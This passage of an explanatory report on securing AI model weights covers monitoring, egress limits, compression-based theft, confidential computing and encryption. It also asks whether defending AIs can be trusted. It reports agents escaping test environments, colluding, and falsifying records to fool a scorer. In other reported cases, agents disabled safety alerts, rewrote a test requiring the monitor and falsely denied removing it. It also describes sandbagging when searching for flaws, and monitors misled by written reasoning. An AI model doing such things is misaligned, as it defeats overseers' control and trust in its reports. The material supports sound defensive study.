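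In February 2026, Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 monitoring its employees' use of AI coding agents. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands, along with earlier actions in the same session. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

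Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months, covering more than 99.9% of traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most serious kind. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as some they hadn't noticed. But OpenAI can't yet measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in real use.

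In one case, an AI agent that had been refused access disguised its actions and split the work into small steps that each looked harmless alone. A human spy could do the same, which is a good reason to review whole sessions and not just single commands.

AI also investigates alerts. Anthropic's security team uses Claude to look up the background to each alert in Slack messages, documents and code, then label it and give a confidence score. Google's investigation agent had handled more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, taking about a minute on each, and Google Cloud says the agent can help automate closing them. Those figures don't show how many real attacks the agent dismissed.

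Published detection rates come from tests, some of them very small. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used two sets of security alerts to test newer models than Tsegai and colleagues did.

| What was tested | Attacks in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitor, on subtle attacks in simulated sessions | 187 | 91% |
| Anthropic's monitor, on simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
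| Anthropic's monitor, on attacks from other outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Anthropic's monitor, on real sessions edited by hand | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-5, on security alerts | 50 and 5 | 96% and 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the same alerts | 50 and 5 | 100% and 80% |
| Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned investigator | 225 | 97% |

None of these tests involved a human spy with legitimate access. Anthropic's monitor looks for misbehaving AI agents, and the company tested only the model that raises flags, not the one that discards most of the false alarms. If the second model discards real attacks as often as the common designs tested by Tsegai and colleagues did, the 91% detection rate could fall to about 54%.

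Good data on insiders is also scarce. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the most widely used collection lacks records from login services and has no examples of employees being tricked. Its own benchmark uses a simulated company and includes "ghost logins", where someone signs in and then does nothing visible. To detect one, the AI has to notice that expected activity is missing. The ten models tested were about equally good at picking out suspicious cases, but some were clearly better at reaching the right verdict.

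Monitoring can only catch activity that it covers. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to ai.rud.is's (2026) commentary on the company's risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a worse gap. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters on contractors' conversations and the logging, so no reviewer saw what the filters would have blocked. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

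Those filters dealt with biological weapons, but the same kind of mistake could disable a monitor that protects weights. A company could catch such a mistake by regularly staging a fake theft and checking that the alarm reaches a person. The tests would also show how many real thefts the reviewers might be missing, and give them a reason to stay alert.

### Privacy and research speed

An AI can judge an employee's three o'clock login much better if it knows what he is working on and what he told his colleagues last night, but it has to read his messages to know this. One reader of Shlegeris's proposal remarked that cheap AI labour makes almost total surveillance possible, which is terrifying in private life but might be justified in a few very high-stakes settings.

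Companies may use AI to find employees who talk to the press, as well as spies. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report that OpenAI's security team gives the chatbot news stories about the company and has it search internal documents, Slack and email for possible sources. Such a search can also identify an employee who told a journalist about a safety problem. If employees expect that, some will keep quiet about problems the company needs to hear about.

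OpenAI limits its coding monitor's intrusion on privacy by showing human reviewers only the conversations that look problematic. Employees still have to trust whoever decides what counts as a problem. A company could share its rules for flagging conversations with staff and let someone outside the security team check that the AI follows them. It could also limit the closest monitoring to the small group who work directly with the weights.

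Protecting privacy can create gaps in security, too. Anthropic let a small minority of employees opt out of its monitor, in some cases because they worked with customers' data that the monitor couldn't adequately protect. Those employees had access to sensitive data and less supervision than their colleagues. The monitor's records also need protection, since a spy who obtained them could read all the monitored employees' work in one place.

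The effect on research speed depends mostly on whether the AI checks commands before or after they run. Suppose the company with a million commands a day has 1,000 employees, and each check takes two seconds. Checking every command before it runs would add about 556 hours of waiting a day, or 33 minutes per employee, though much of that would delay AI agents rather than people. False alarms would take up far less time, because each employee would trigger about one a day and an AI could usually clear it in a minute.

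OpenAI's monitor avoids the delay by reviewing sessions within 30 minutes after they end. With an egress limit of one gigabyte a day, spread evenly, only about 21 megabytes could leave in that time. That is a tiny fraction of the weights but more than enough to contain an algorithmic secret. A company could therefore check commands before they run on the few machines that hold weights or its most valuable code, and review activity on the rest afterwards. Anthropic already has an AI that blocks actions before they run, but built it to stop models from escaping test environments.

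## Network limits, hardware and encryption

Suppose a spy has fooled the AI that reviews commands, or an attacker has found a flaw that every AI search missed, and can now read the weights on a server. The company can still keep the weights from leaving, or make the stolen data useless. AI can help build these barriers, though AI progress can also weaken them, and AI can't supply them alone because they depend on devices, chips and buildings as well as software.

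### Setting an egress limit

Under an egress limit, the time it takes to remove a file is its size divided by the permitted rate, so at one megabyte a second, two terabytes of weights take about 23 days:

2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

Someone may well notice the theft in that time. But if the limit is just software on the server, an intruder who controls the server can switch it off. Thiergart and colleagues want separate hardware to enforce the limit at the edge of the protected network, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft.

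Choosing the rate is harder, because the model's legitimate output has to fit under it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that a model like GPT-4 has about 100 million daily users, who each receive ten pages of text a day. That adds up to three terabytes a day, while the weights take up 3.6 terabytes. If a thief could use all of a limit high enough for the customers, they could extract the weights in little more than a day. So a company that sells access online also has to check that outgoing data looks like genuine answers, which forces a thief to hide the weights inside them.

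The limit can be much tighter for a model that only the company's researchers use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's long reasoning inside the protected network, moving programs that need a lot of data into that network, and sending out only summaries of results. AI could do much of this work, though people still have to install the hardware. It could trace what leaves the network, rewrite programs that send too much, and write the program that checks outgoing data, along with a proof that it works.

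### How compression shrinks the safety margin

A thief can compress a model's weights before stealing them, so there is less data to move. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* found that weights can be compressed much further than companies normally compress them, because a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can accept a slow and expensive repair of the model afterwards. The repair still costs far less than training a model from scratch.

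The researchers estimated the number of days a theft would take with this formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the size of the weights, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the company has a fixed chance d of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − d)^T.

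For a model like GPT-4, they assumed that a thief could control at most 200,000 accounts and hide data in at most a tenth of the output, and that compression would leave 1/32 of the file. Putting those values into the formula gives these times:

| What an average user receives each day | Time to remove the full weights | Time after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
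| The same, plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Compression also makes detection less useful. For the row with one image, assume the company has a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, ten times what the researchers assumed. The thief would then succeed about 31% of the time with the full weights but 96% of the time with the compressed ones, because stealing the compressed weights takes only four days.

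These numbers probably understate defenders' chances in some ways. The formula uses a fixed daily chance of detection, but running 200,000 fake accounts would presumably attract more attention than 200. Compressing the weights on the company's own servers also takes computing power, which someone might notice.

The evidence for extreme compression also comes mostly from small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.5% on a general knowledge test before compression and 54.9% after what the researchers count as 16-fold compression. At twice that compression, it scored 48.4%. Guessing scores about 25%. The researchers also suggest that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers in a larger model matched the originals, and they didn't test what that model could still do.

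Even 16-fold compression would cut the 23 days in the first example to about 35 hours, and the company would have to lower its limit from one megabyte a second to about 63 kilobytes a second to restore the 23 days. A company should calculate the removal time from the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, and recalculate it as compression improves. If AI helps researchers find better compression, a limit that was safe when engineers set it can become unsafe even if the network hasn't changed.

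### Defences against compressed theft

The table suggests an easy improvement, which is to use separate servers to turn the model's output into speech, images and video. The servers that hold the language model's weights then only need to send text. This moves the company from the bottom row towards the top one, although it must also protect the weights of the programs that generate the video.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also tested three defences that change the weights. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers could get around this with little computation for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

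The researchers were most hopeful about forensic watermarking, which hides a label in each copy of the weights to record when and where the company made it. Adding the label to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after training the model further. But they didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it.

If a criminal sells stolen weights or posts them online, a watermark helps the company prove that the model is stolen and work out which server it came from. The watermark doesn't stop the theft, and the company would never get a chance to check for it if a state ran the stolen model in secret.

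### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even while a chip calculates with them. In a typical system:

1. The weights reach the server in encrypted form.
2. The chip produces a signed report of its identity and of the software it started with, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
3. A separate system checks the report and releases the decryption key only if everything matches.
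4. The chip decrypts the weights in an area that the rest of the machine can't read.
5. It encrypts the results again before letting them out.

The technology is already on sale, and Gekker and colleagues describe partnerships between AI companies and cloud providers to use it when models answer customers' queries. Protecting the weights during training and research has received less attention.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites figures showing that confidential computing typically adds 10–20% to response times, and suggests this is one reason most AI models still run without it. The protection also has gaps. AI chips control who can read their memory but don't encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Someone with physical access to the memory may therefore be able to read the weights. The largest protected system covers a single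 rack of Nvidia chips, so a model that runs across several racks has to send data outside the protected system.

Thiergart and colleagues add that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection relies on the ordinary processor next to the AI chip, and that chipmakers don't claim to stop physical attacks. They also worry about an attacker who runs approved operations in an unintended order. Each operation might be harmless alone, but together they could copy out the weights. One solution is to allow only approved sequences, and AI could help by searching for dangerous combinations and proving that the permitted ones are safe. But software can't make a chip encrypt its memory or resist drilling, so a company has to wait for new chips to get those features.

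### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM is a software defence for a company's existing chips. Programs that run AI models usually load the weights into memory in large, continuous blocks and in a predictable order. An attacker who can read the chip's raw memory, for example from another machine in a rented data centre, can use this order to rebuild the model.

CloakLM breaks the pattern by loading the layers in random order, scattering the pieces around the chip's memory and moving them from time to time. The program running the model keeps a map of where they are. CloakLM also fills the idle connection between the chip and the rest of the machine with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data through it.

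In tests on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in the models' responses. Scrambling the memory took 1.5 to 3 seconds. In the two cases where they measured it, the share of the memory in continuous blocks fell from over 90% to under 3%. When they attacked an unprotected system, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time.

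The attack tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave the right answer. Sixty-four megabytes contains 32 two-megabyte pieces, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders, far too many to try. But an attacker who could tell whether two pieces belong together could rebuild the sequence with a few hundred comparisons. The pieces aren't encrypted, and nobody has shown that future AI systems couldn't learn to match them.

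CloakLM also does not protect against an attacker who controls the server and can read the map. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible. It is still worth having because it adds little overhead and a company can install it without waiting for new chips. It also works alongside confidential computing, which leaves the weights readable in the memory that CloakLM scrambles.

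### Hardware that never releases the weights

A more ambitious idea is the secure weight module (SWM), a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations with them. It takes in questions and returns answers, but has no command for reading the weights. If someone tries to open the device, it erases the weights.

An SWM's advantage over confidential computing is simplicity. Today's protected systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in one may expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system and only a few functions, so engineers would have a much better chance of proving its design correct. AI could help a lot with both the design and the proof.

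Building such a module would still take years. Gekker and colleagues report estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop casings that resist tampering by a state, and think the complete module is probably several years away. Their target is for it to slow the model down by less than 10%. AI might shorten the design work, but it can't do much to shorten manufacturing or the time experts need to attack prototypes with drills, probes and X-rays.

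A competitor could still copy the abilities of a model protected by an SWM by sending it millions of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Restricting how much detail each answer contains makes this harder, but Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for many uses. An SWM also only answers questions and can't train the next model, so a company would need another way to protect its training clusters.

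### What the SL5 standard requires

The draft SL5 standard combines several of these barriers. The network that holds the models has no connection to the outside world. It contains even more isolated areas, called weight enclaves, where the most sensitive models run. Engineers have to write and test code elsewhere, and sign it before it goes into an enclave.

The standard doesn't say which of its requirements AI could help with, but the work divides fairly clearly:

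| Requirement | What AI could do | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| A network with no outside connections | Plan it, find forgotten connections and adapt programs to run on it | Laying separate cables and setting up secure offices |
| Weight enclaves with a hardware limit on outgoing data | Write and check the code that runs inside, and reduce how much data has to leave | Installing the hardware and fitting each enclave into one building |
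| AI chips that keep other parts of the machine out, encrypt data sent between chips and resist tampering | Help design and test them | Persuading a chipmaker early enough, then manufacturing |
| Sealed rooms and shielded server racks | Draw up and check the plans | Construction and inspection |
| Five levels of staff vetting | Search records and flag changes | Interviews, and possibly new legal powers |
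| Screening of all outside data for attacks on AI | Do most of the screening | Finding a method that works against a state |

Software can't meet the requirements for rooms, racks and chips. The racks in a weight enclave have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. These signals could leak information accidentally, and Thiergart and colleagues mention that an advanced model might also vary them deliberately to send a message out. The protected rooms can't contain wireless devices, and nobody may be alone in them. Staff without the highest level of vetting need a constant escort, even to repair the air conditioning.

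Data screening is mostly a software problem that nobody yet knows how to solve well enough, so a faster building programme wouldn't help. Text or code from outside could contain prompt injections, including some aimed at the AI systems that review code for security. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to hold all such data in a separate area until it passes automatic checks, with people reviewing what the checks flag. They admit that the best available methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

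Some requirements would also change how companies train models. Two weight enclaves can't have a direct network connection, so any transfer above the limit has to travel on an encrypted disk. A company that wanted to train one model in several cities might have to drive the updates between them every day, which may not be practical. The alternative is a fast encrypted link, but it is unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state attacker.

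### Secrets that fit through any limit

An egress limit can't prevent the theft of an algorithmic secret that fits in a short note, because any limit low enough to block the note would also block the model's answers.

Algorithmic secrets lack what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a natural "size defense". A network limit would slightly slow the theft of large secrets, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but a secret's value has little to do with its size. The experts they consulted pointed out that the idea behind the transformer, the design that most modern language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Stolen weights can also reveal some of these ideas, so protecting the weights helps a bit.

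Their main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third level has formal lists of who may know what. At the fourth, encryption and the operating system keep the compartments' files apart. At the fifth, nobody who works in one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another. Researchers at that level couldn't work from home, would face travel restrictions and might live on site.

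AI could take over much of the tedious work, such as labelling documents, keeping lists current and spotting misplaced files. It could also help with "canary traps", where a company gives people slightly different false details and sees which version leaks.

But AI tools can also cause leaks. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might answer an engineer's question with a method from a compartment the engineer isn't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this as one way to lose a secret, and at the fourth level they would ban coding assistants that run on outside computers. A company could give each compartment its own assistant, which would be safer but less useful, since research often advances by combining ideas from different teams.

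Most of the experts from the intelligence world thought that shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Whether they are worth it depends partly on how long a secret stays valuable. Some secrets give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else has the same idea, and others do so for years. If AI speeds up research everywhere, competitors will probably rediscover secrets sooner, and an expensive building that takes years to finish will protect each one for less time.

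### Encryption when AI can find new attacks

Most of the barriers above rely on encryption. A company protects weights on a disk by scrambling them with a secret key, usually using a method called AES. Before one machine sends weights to another, the two agree on a key using public-key cryptography, which works even if someone is reading everything they send. Digital signatures, which also use public-key cryptography, let a chip check that a program or firmware comes from the company or the manufacturer.

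A thief can't use encrypted weights without the key. But an AES key is at most 32 bytes long, too small for any egress limit to stop it from leaving, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key to decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to keep its keys in a separate store that the rest of the machine can't read. A thief without the key could still keep the encrypted file until someone finds a way to break the encryption. The weights would lose value in the meantime, which gives the company some protection, but AI might help someone break the encryption sooner.

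AI can already improve on attacks that human cryptographers have found. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had broken two test keys for HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model took a few hours on one server to recover enough information to forge signatures. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with different mathematics. HAWK was only a candidate for standardization by NIST, the US standards agency, so the attacks didn't affect any system in use.

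The same model improved on the best known attack against a shortened version of AES-128, which no one had improved since 2013. The full AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on only seven. It also requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 blocks of data chosen by the attacker. A machine that encrypted a billion billion blocks every second would need more than a million years.

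These two results show that a company can't assume an encryption method will stay as strong as it was when engineers chose it, though they don't give anyone a way to steal weights. A broken signature method could expose weights even if nobody had broken the encryption on the file. Weight enclaves run only signed code, and attestation relies on a signed report, so an attacker who could forge the right signatures might get malicious software accepted as genuine.

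The SL5 standard follows what the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the "Rule of Two", so every link between sites has two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. If one device has a flaw, the other still protects the data. But the standard doesn't require the devices to use mathematically unrelated encryption methods, so a new attack on a shared method could defeat both. A company could avoid this by choosing devices that do. Thiergart and colleagues also note that the NSA certifies stronger devices for government use, which a private company could get only with the government's help.

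The more general answer is to make encryption easy to replace. NIST (2025) calls this "crypto agility" and gives advice on switching methods in software, hardware and firmware without interrupting the systems that use them. AI could do much of this work in software by finding every place where a company uses an old method, writing the replacement and testing it. Chips are harder to update. Manufacturers build the keys for checking firmware into the hardware, and if they also build in the signature method, a company may have to replace the chip when someone breaks that method.

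Even new encryption devices have to wait for testing, because the SL5 standard requires those used between sites to contain components that have passed an official US test. NIST has lost staff who worked on this testing, and an official told CyberScoop that its queue would be in much better shape if they had stayed. The US government also plans to deprecate older methods such as RSA by 2030, because a large quantum computer could break them. If an AI found a new attack in a few hours, companies could wait months or years for approved replacements.

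## Whether the AI that builds the defences can be trusted with them

An AI that builds these barriers will know better than anyone how to get past them. To write a good approval gate, it has to think of every way someone might get a file through without approval. If the file contains the AI's own weights, the same knowledge would help it copy itself out, or let in a spy who had fooled it. Locksmiths have this kind of knowledge too, but the locks they build aren't meant to confine them.

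A mild version of this conflict of interest already exists. OpenAI's internal coding agents can read some of the code behind the company's safeguards and could in some cases try to change it, according to IT Brief Australia. Anthropic (2025) listed ways a model could lead to catastrophe, including self-exfiltration and backdoors (hidden means of access) that it might leave in code for later models to use. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it rated the security of the weights as only weak protection against self-exfiltration. It relied more on its judgements that the model probably had no inclination to exfiltrate itself and that it couldn't do very much harm if it did.

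### Error, manipulation and unintended aims

Suppose the defending AI writes the program that enforces an egress limit, but the program doesn't count one kind of traffic, so data can leave that way without using up the limit. The AI may have made a mistake. Someone may have manipulated it, for example with a prompt injection in a manual claiming that this traffic was exempt. Or the AI may have left the gap on purpose, because training gave it an aim that its developers didn't intend.

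The same faulty code can be more or less dangerous depending on why the AI wrote it. Nobody knows about an honest mistake at first, so the company has a fair chance of finding it before a thief does. If someone manipulated the AI, at least one outsider already knows where the gap is. An AI that left a gap deliberately could put it where reviewers are least likely to look and have an innocent explanation ready. More capable models should make fewer honest mistakes, but they would also be better at hiding deliberate gaps.

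An AI can have an unintended aim without wanting freedom. It may, for example, be determined to finish a task regardless of the rules, and most of the evidence from 2026 looks like this.

### What models did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of July 2026 tests of how well several OpenAI models could attack software. OpenAI meant the AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of the test environment. Three investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

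The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also worked on ways to falsify records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

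OpenAI reported no theft of weights. But the agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so models can already defeat some of a leading company's internal defences without anyone telling them to. The incident is weaker evidence about what good defences can do, because OpenAI hadn't switched on many of its defences. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

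These agents were assigned to attack software, and an AI assigned to protect a network might behave differently. But the way the agents influenced one another should worry anyone planning to have copies of a model check each other. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems and held back, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part.

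After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, from 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' computers. Anthropic found a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test, and Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

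Anthropic first blamed this mostly on the faulty setup, since the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

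Claude didn't have to break out of anything in these tests, so they are weak evidence about whether it could escape from Anthropic's own systems, but better evidence about its judgement. A defending AI must constantly interpret ambiguous evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar laptop. If it tends to choose whichever interpretation lets it finish the job, it may also dismiss signs that its own egress limit has a gap. Newer models do better, but not well enough for that role. In a simulated version of one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time.

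Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes the case closest to a model guarding itself. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing routine engineering had weakened the system that watches for misbehaving AI. A researcher had told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to post anything in Slack while searching it. The agent first decided that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed its decision and told the second to turn the alerts off, which it did. The monitor kept recording problems, but nobody received the alerts.

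The other agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, had an explicit instruction never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to another agent, it loosened the instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate", and both agents then took that as permission to remove it. They also replaced an automatic test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. When the user asked directly whether the monitor was gone, Astra wrongly answered that it hadn't removed it.

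OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating and said it had no satisfying explanation yet, Help Net Security reported. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but is building tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. A disabled alarm helps a thief equally under either explanation, but the explanation matters for predicting when an agent will disable one. An agent that tends to evade monitoring will do it when it has something to hide, rather than more or less at random as a careless agent would.

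METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) describes an incident from an October report by Anthropic, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while demonstrating how to use web pages. None of the cases in Anthropic's report involved the company's internal systems.

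### Asking a model to break out

Since it developed Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes that hold them during training and testing. After the July incidents, Anthropic also set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models for hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and said that it follows them itself. Before a test begins:

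1. The model reads the sandbox's configuration and looks for weaknesses.
2. It tries to escape, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
3. If it gets out, it has to stop and report how.
4. People supervise closely throughout.

Anthropic's review of recent internal tests found that staff had made several mistakes in setting up sandboxes and that models had exploited these mistakes. None of them led to a breach of outside systems. OpenAI is automating attacks by its own models on the barriers between its systems.

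When a model reports a flaw, the report is useful whatever the model's motives, because engineers can reproduce the escape, confirm that it works and close the gap. But the report doesn't prove that the model has disclosed every flaw it found. A model that wanted to escape could report nine routes to earn trust and conceal a tenth.

When a model reports no flaws, that is much weaker evidence, because it may have found some and withheld them. Deliberately underperforming in this way is called sandbagging. In April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was somewhat likely to fail to break out of its sandboxes, but this assumed no "consistent sandbagging" when the model looked for flaws.

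Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Say there is a 50% chance that a sandbox has an escape route. If it does, the model misses it with probability m, and if the model finds it, it hides it with probability h. The chance of silence when there is a route is

x = m + (1 − m) × h

and after a silent search, the chance that a route exists is x / (1 + x).

| Chance the model misses a route | Never hides one | Hides one 10% of the time | Hides one 50% of the time |
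|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 16% | 35% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 34% |
| 0% | 0% | 9% | 33% |

If there is an even chance that a system contains a route for attackers, and a model known to be honest reports none, cutting the model's miss rate from 10% to 1% cuts the chance that a route remains from 9% to 1%. If there is an even chance that the model would hide what it finds, the same improvement barely lowers the risk. A model that finds every route but has a 10% chance of hiding what it finds is only as reassuring as an honest model that misses 10% of routes. It is also more dangerous, because it knows where any remaining route is.

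If human experts or another company's model search the same sandbox and find a flaw that the company's own model should have found easily, that is a warning about the model as well as the sandbox.

### Checking the AI's work

The oldest safeguard is to have people approve what the AI does. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights, and people review most of the important code for its infrastructure. But reviewers can only judge what they notice or what the AI tells them. Astra's user, for example, asked the right question and got a false answer. Warnings don't always help either. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use too long.

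Approval works better when it is based on evidence the AI can't edit. Anthropic runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code where appropriate. For instance, if two machines shouldn't be able to communicate, a test checks that they can't. Such a test would catch many honest mistakes and some deliberate gaps, whatever the AI claimed. It gives no protection if the AI that writes the code can also rewrite the test, as the Astra agents did. Only people, or a different AI, should be able to change the tests.

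A second model can review far more than people can. OpenAI requires one, called Auto-Review, to check all internal use of its coding agent. When OpenAI ran it on records from the Hugging Face attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. Since October it has had specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI has also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it and alert the user.

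The reviewer should be trained separately from the AI it reviews, as with any second search for flaws, and it shouldn't take orders from that AI. The agent working under GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right advice about the alerts but, as a subordinate, followed the orders it was given.

An AI's reasoning can mislead even an independent reviewer. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the Claude incidents. The newest ones, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But one set of monitors that reads records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Reviewing afterwards is also the wrong defence against self-exfiltration, because nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it is on someone else's computer.

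Hiding the AI's reasoning from the reviewer would prevent that kind of persuasion, but it would also remove some of the best evidence. METR (2026) had a researcher play a misbehaving model inside Anthropic for several weeks, and the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that fooling them would be very hard for the models of the time.

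That is reassuring only while models have to write down their plans. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Transformer reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra solved maths problems that take a human expert about half an hour without writing out any steps. It could also keep incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and seemed more likely to do so when it suspected it was being watched.

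Machine-checked proofs avoid much of this difficulty because a sound proof checker rejects false steps even from a hostile AI. But the AI could deliberately propose a faulty specification to leave a gap like the one that let Carol take the weights, so people or a different AI have to decide what the proof must show. If they do, and the server runs the proved program, a small gate is probably the safest thing to let an untrusted AI build.

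### Bringing in outsiders

Employees may share the AI's blind spots, and their company has an interest in a favourable answer. Outside testers help, but so far the companies have decided what most of them could see. Wijk and colleagues had six days in total at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions they could investigate. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards worked or the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, the two topics that matter most for the security of weights. The investigators also had so much to read that they had to delegate a lot of it to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Bringing in outside testers may therefore not free a company from relying on AI.

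METR's access to Anthropic has improved. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In October, six METR employees received access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, and the right to publish without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can still remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of its models.

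These removals can be large. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them. A report on the defences around weights would probably need at least as many redactions, because the details could help a thief.

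### Keeping the keys elsewhere

An AI can design an approval gate without being able to approve requests, sign the gate's code, install it or decrypt the weights. If different people and machines hold those powers, an AI trying to escape needs someone else to make a mistake.

This slows the work down, which is a problem when an attack is under way. A compromise is to let the defending AI restrict access but not restore it. It could immediately cut off a suspicious connection or suspend an account, and a person would have to reverse the decision. The worst it could do with those powers is stop people from working. That could still be serious if it locked out the security team, so they would need a way back in that the AI doesn't control.

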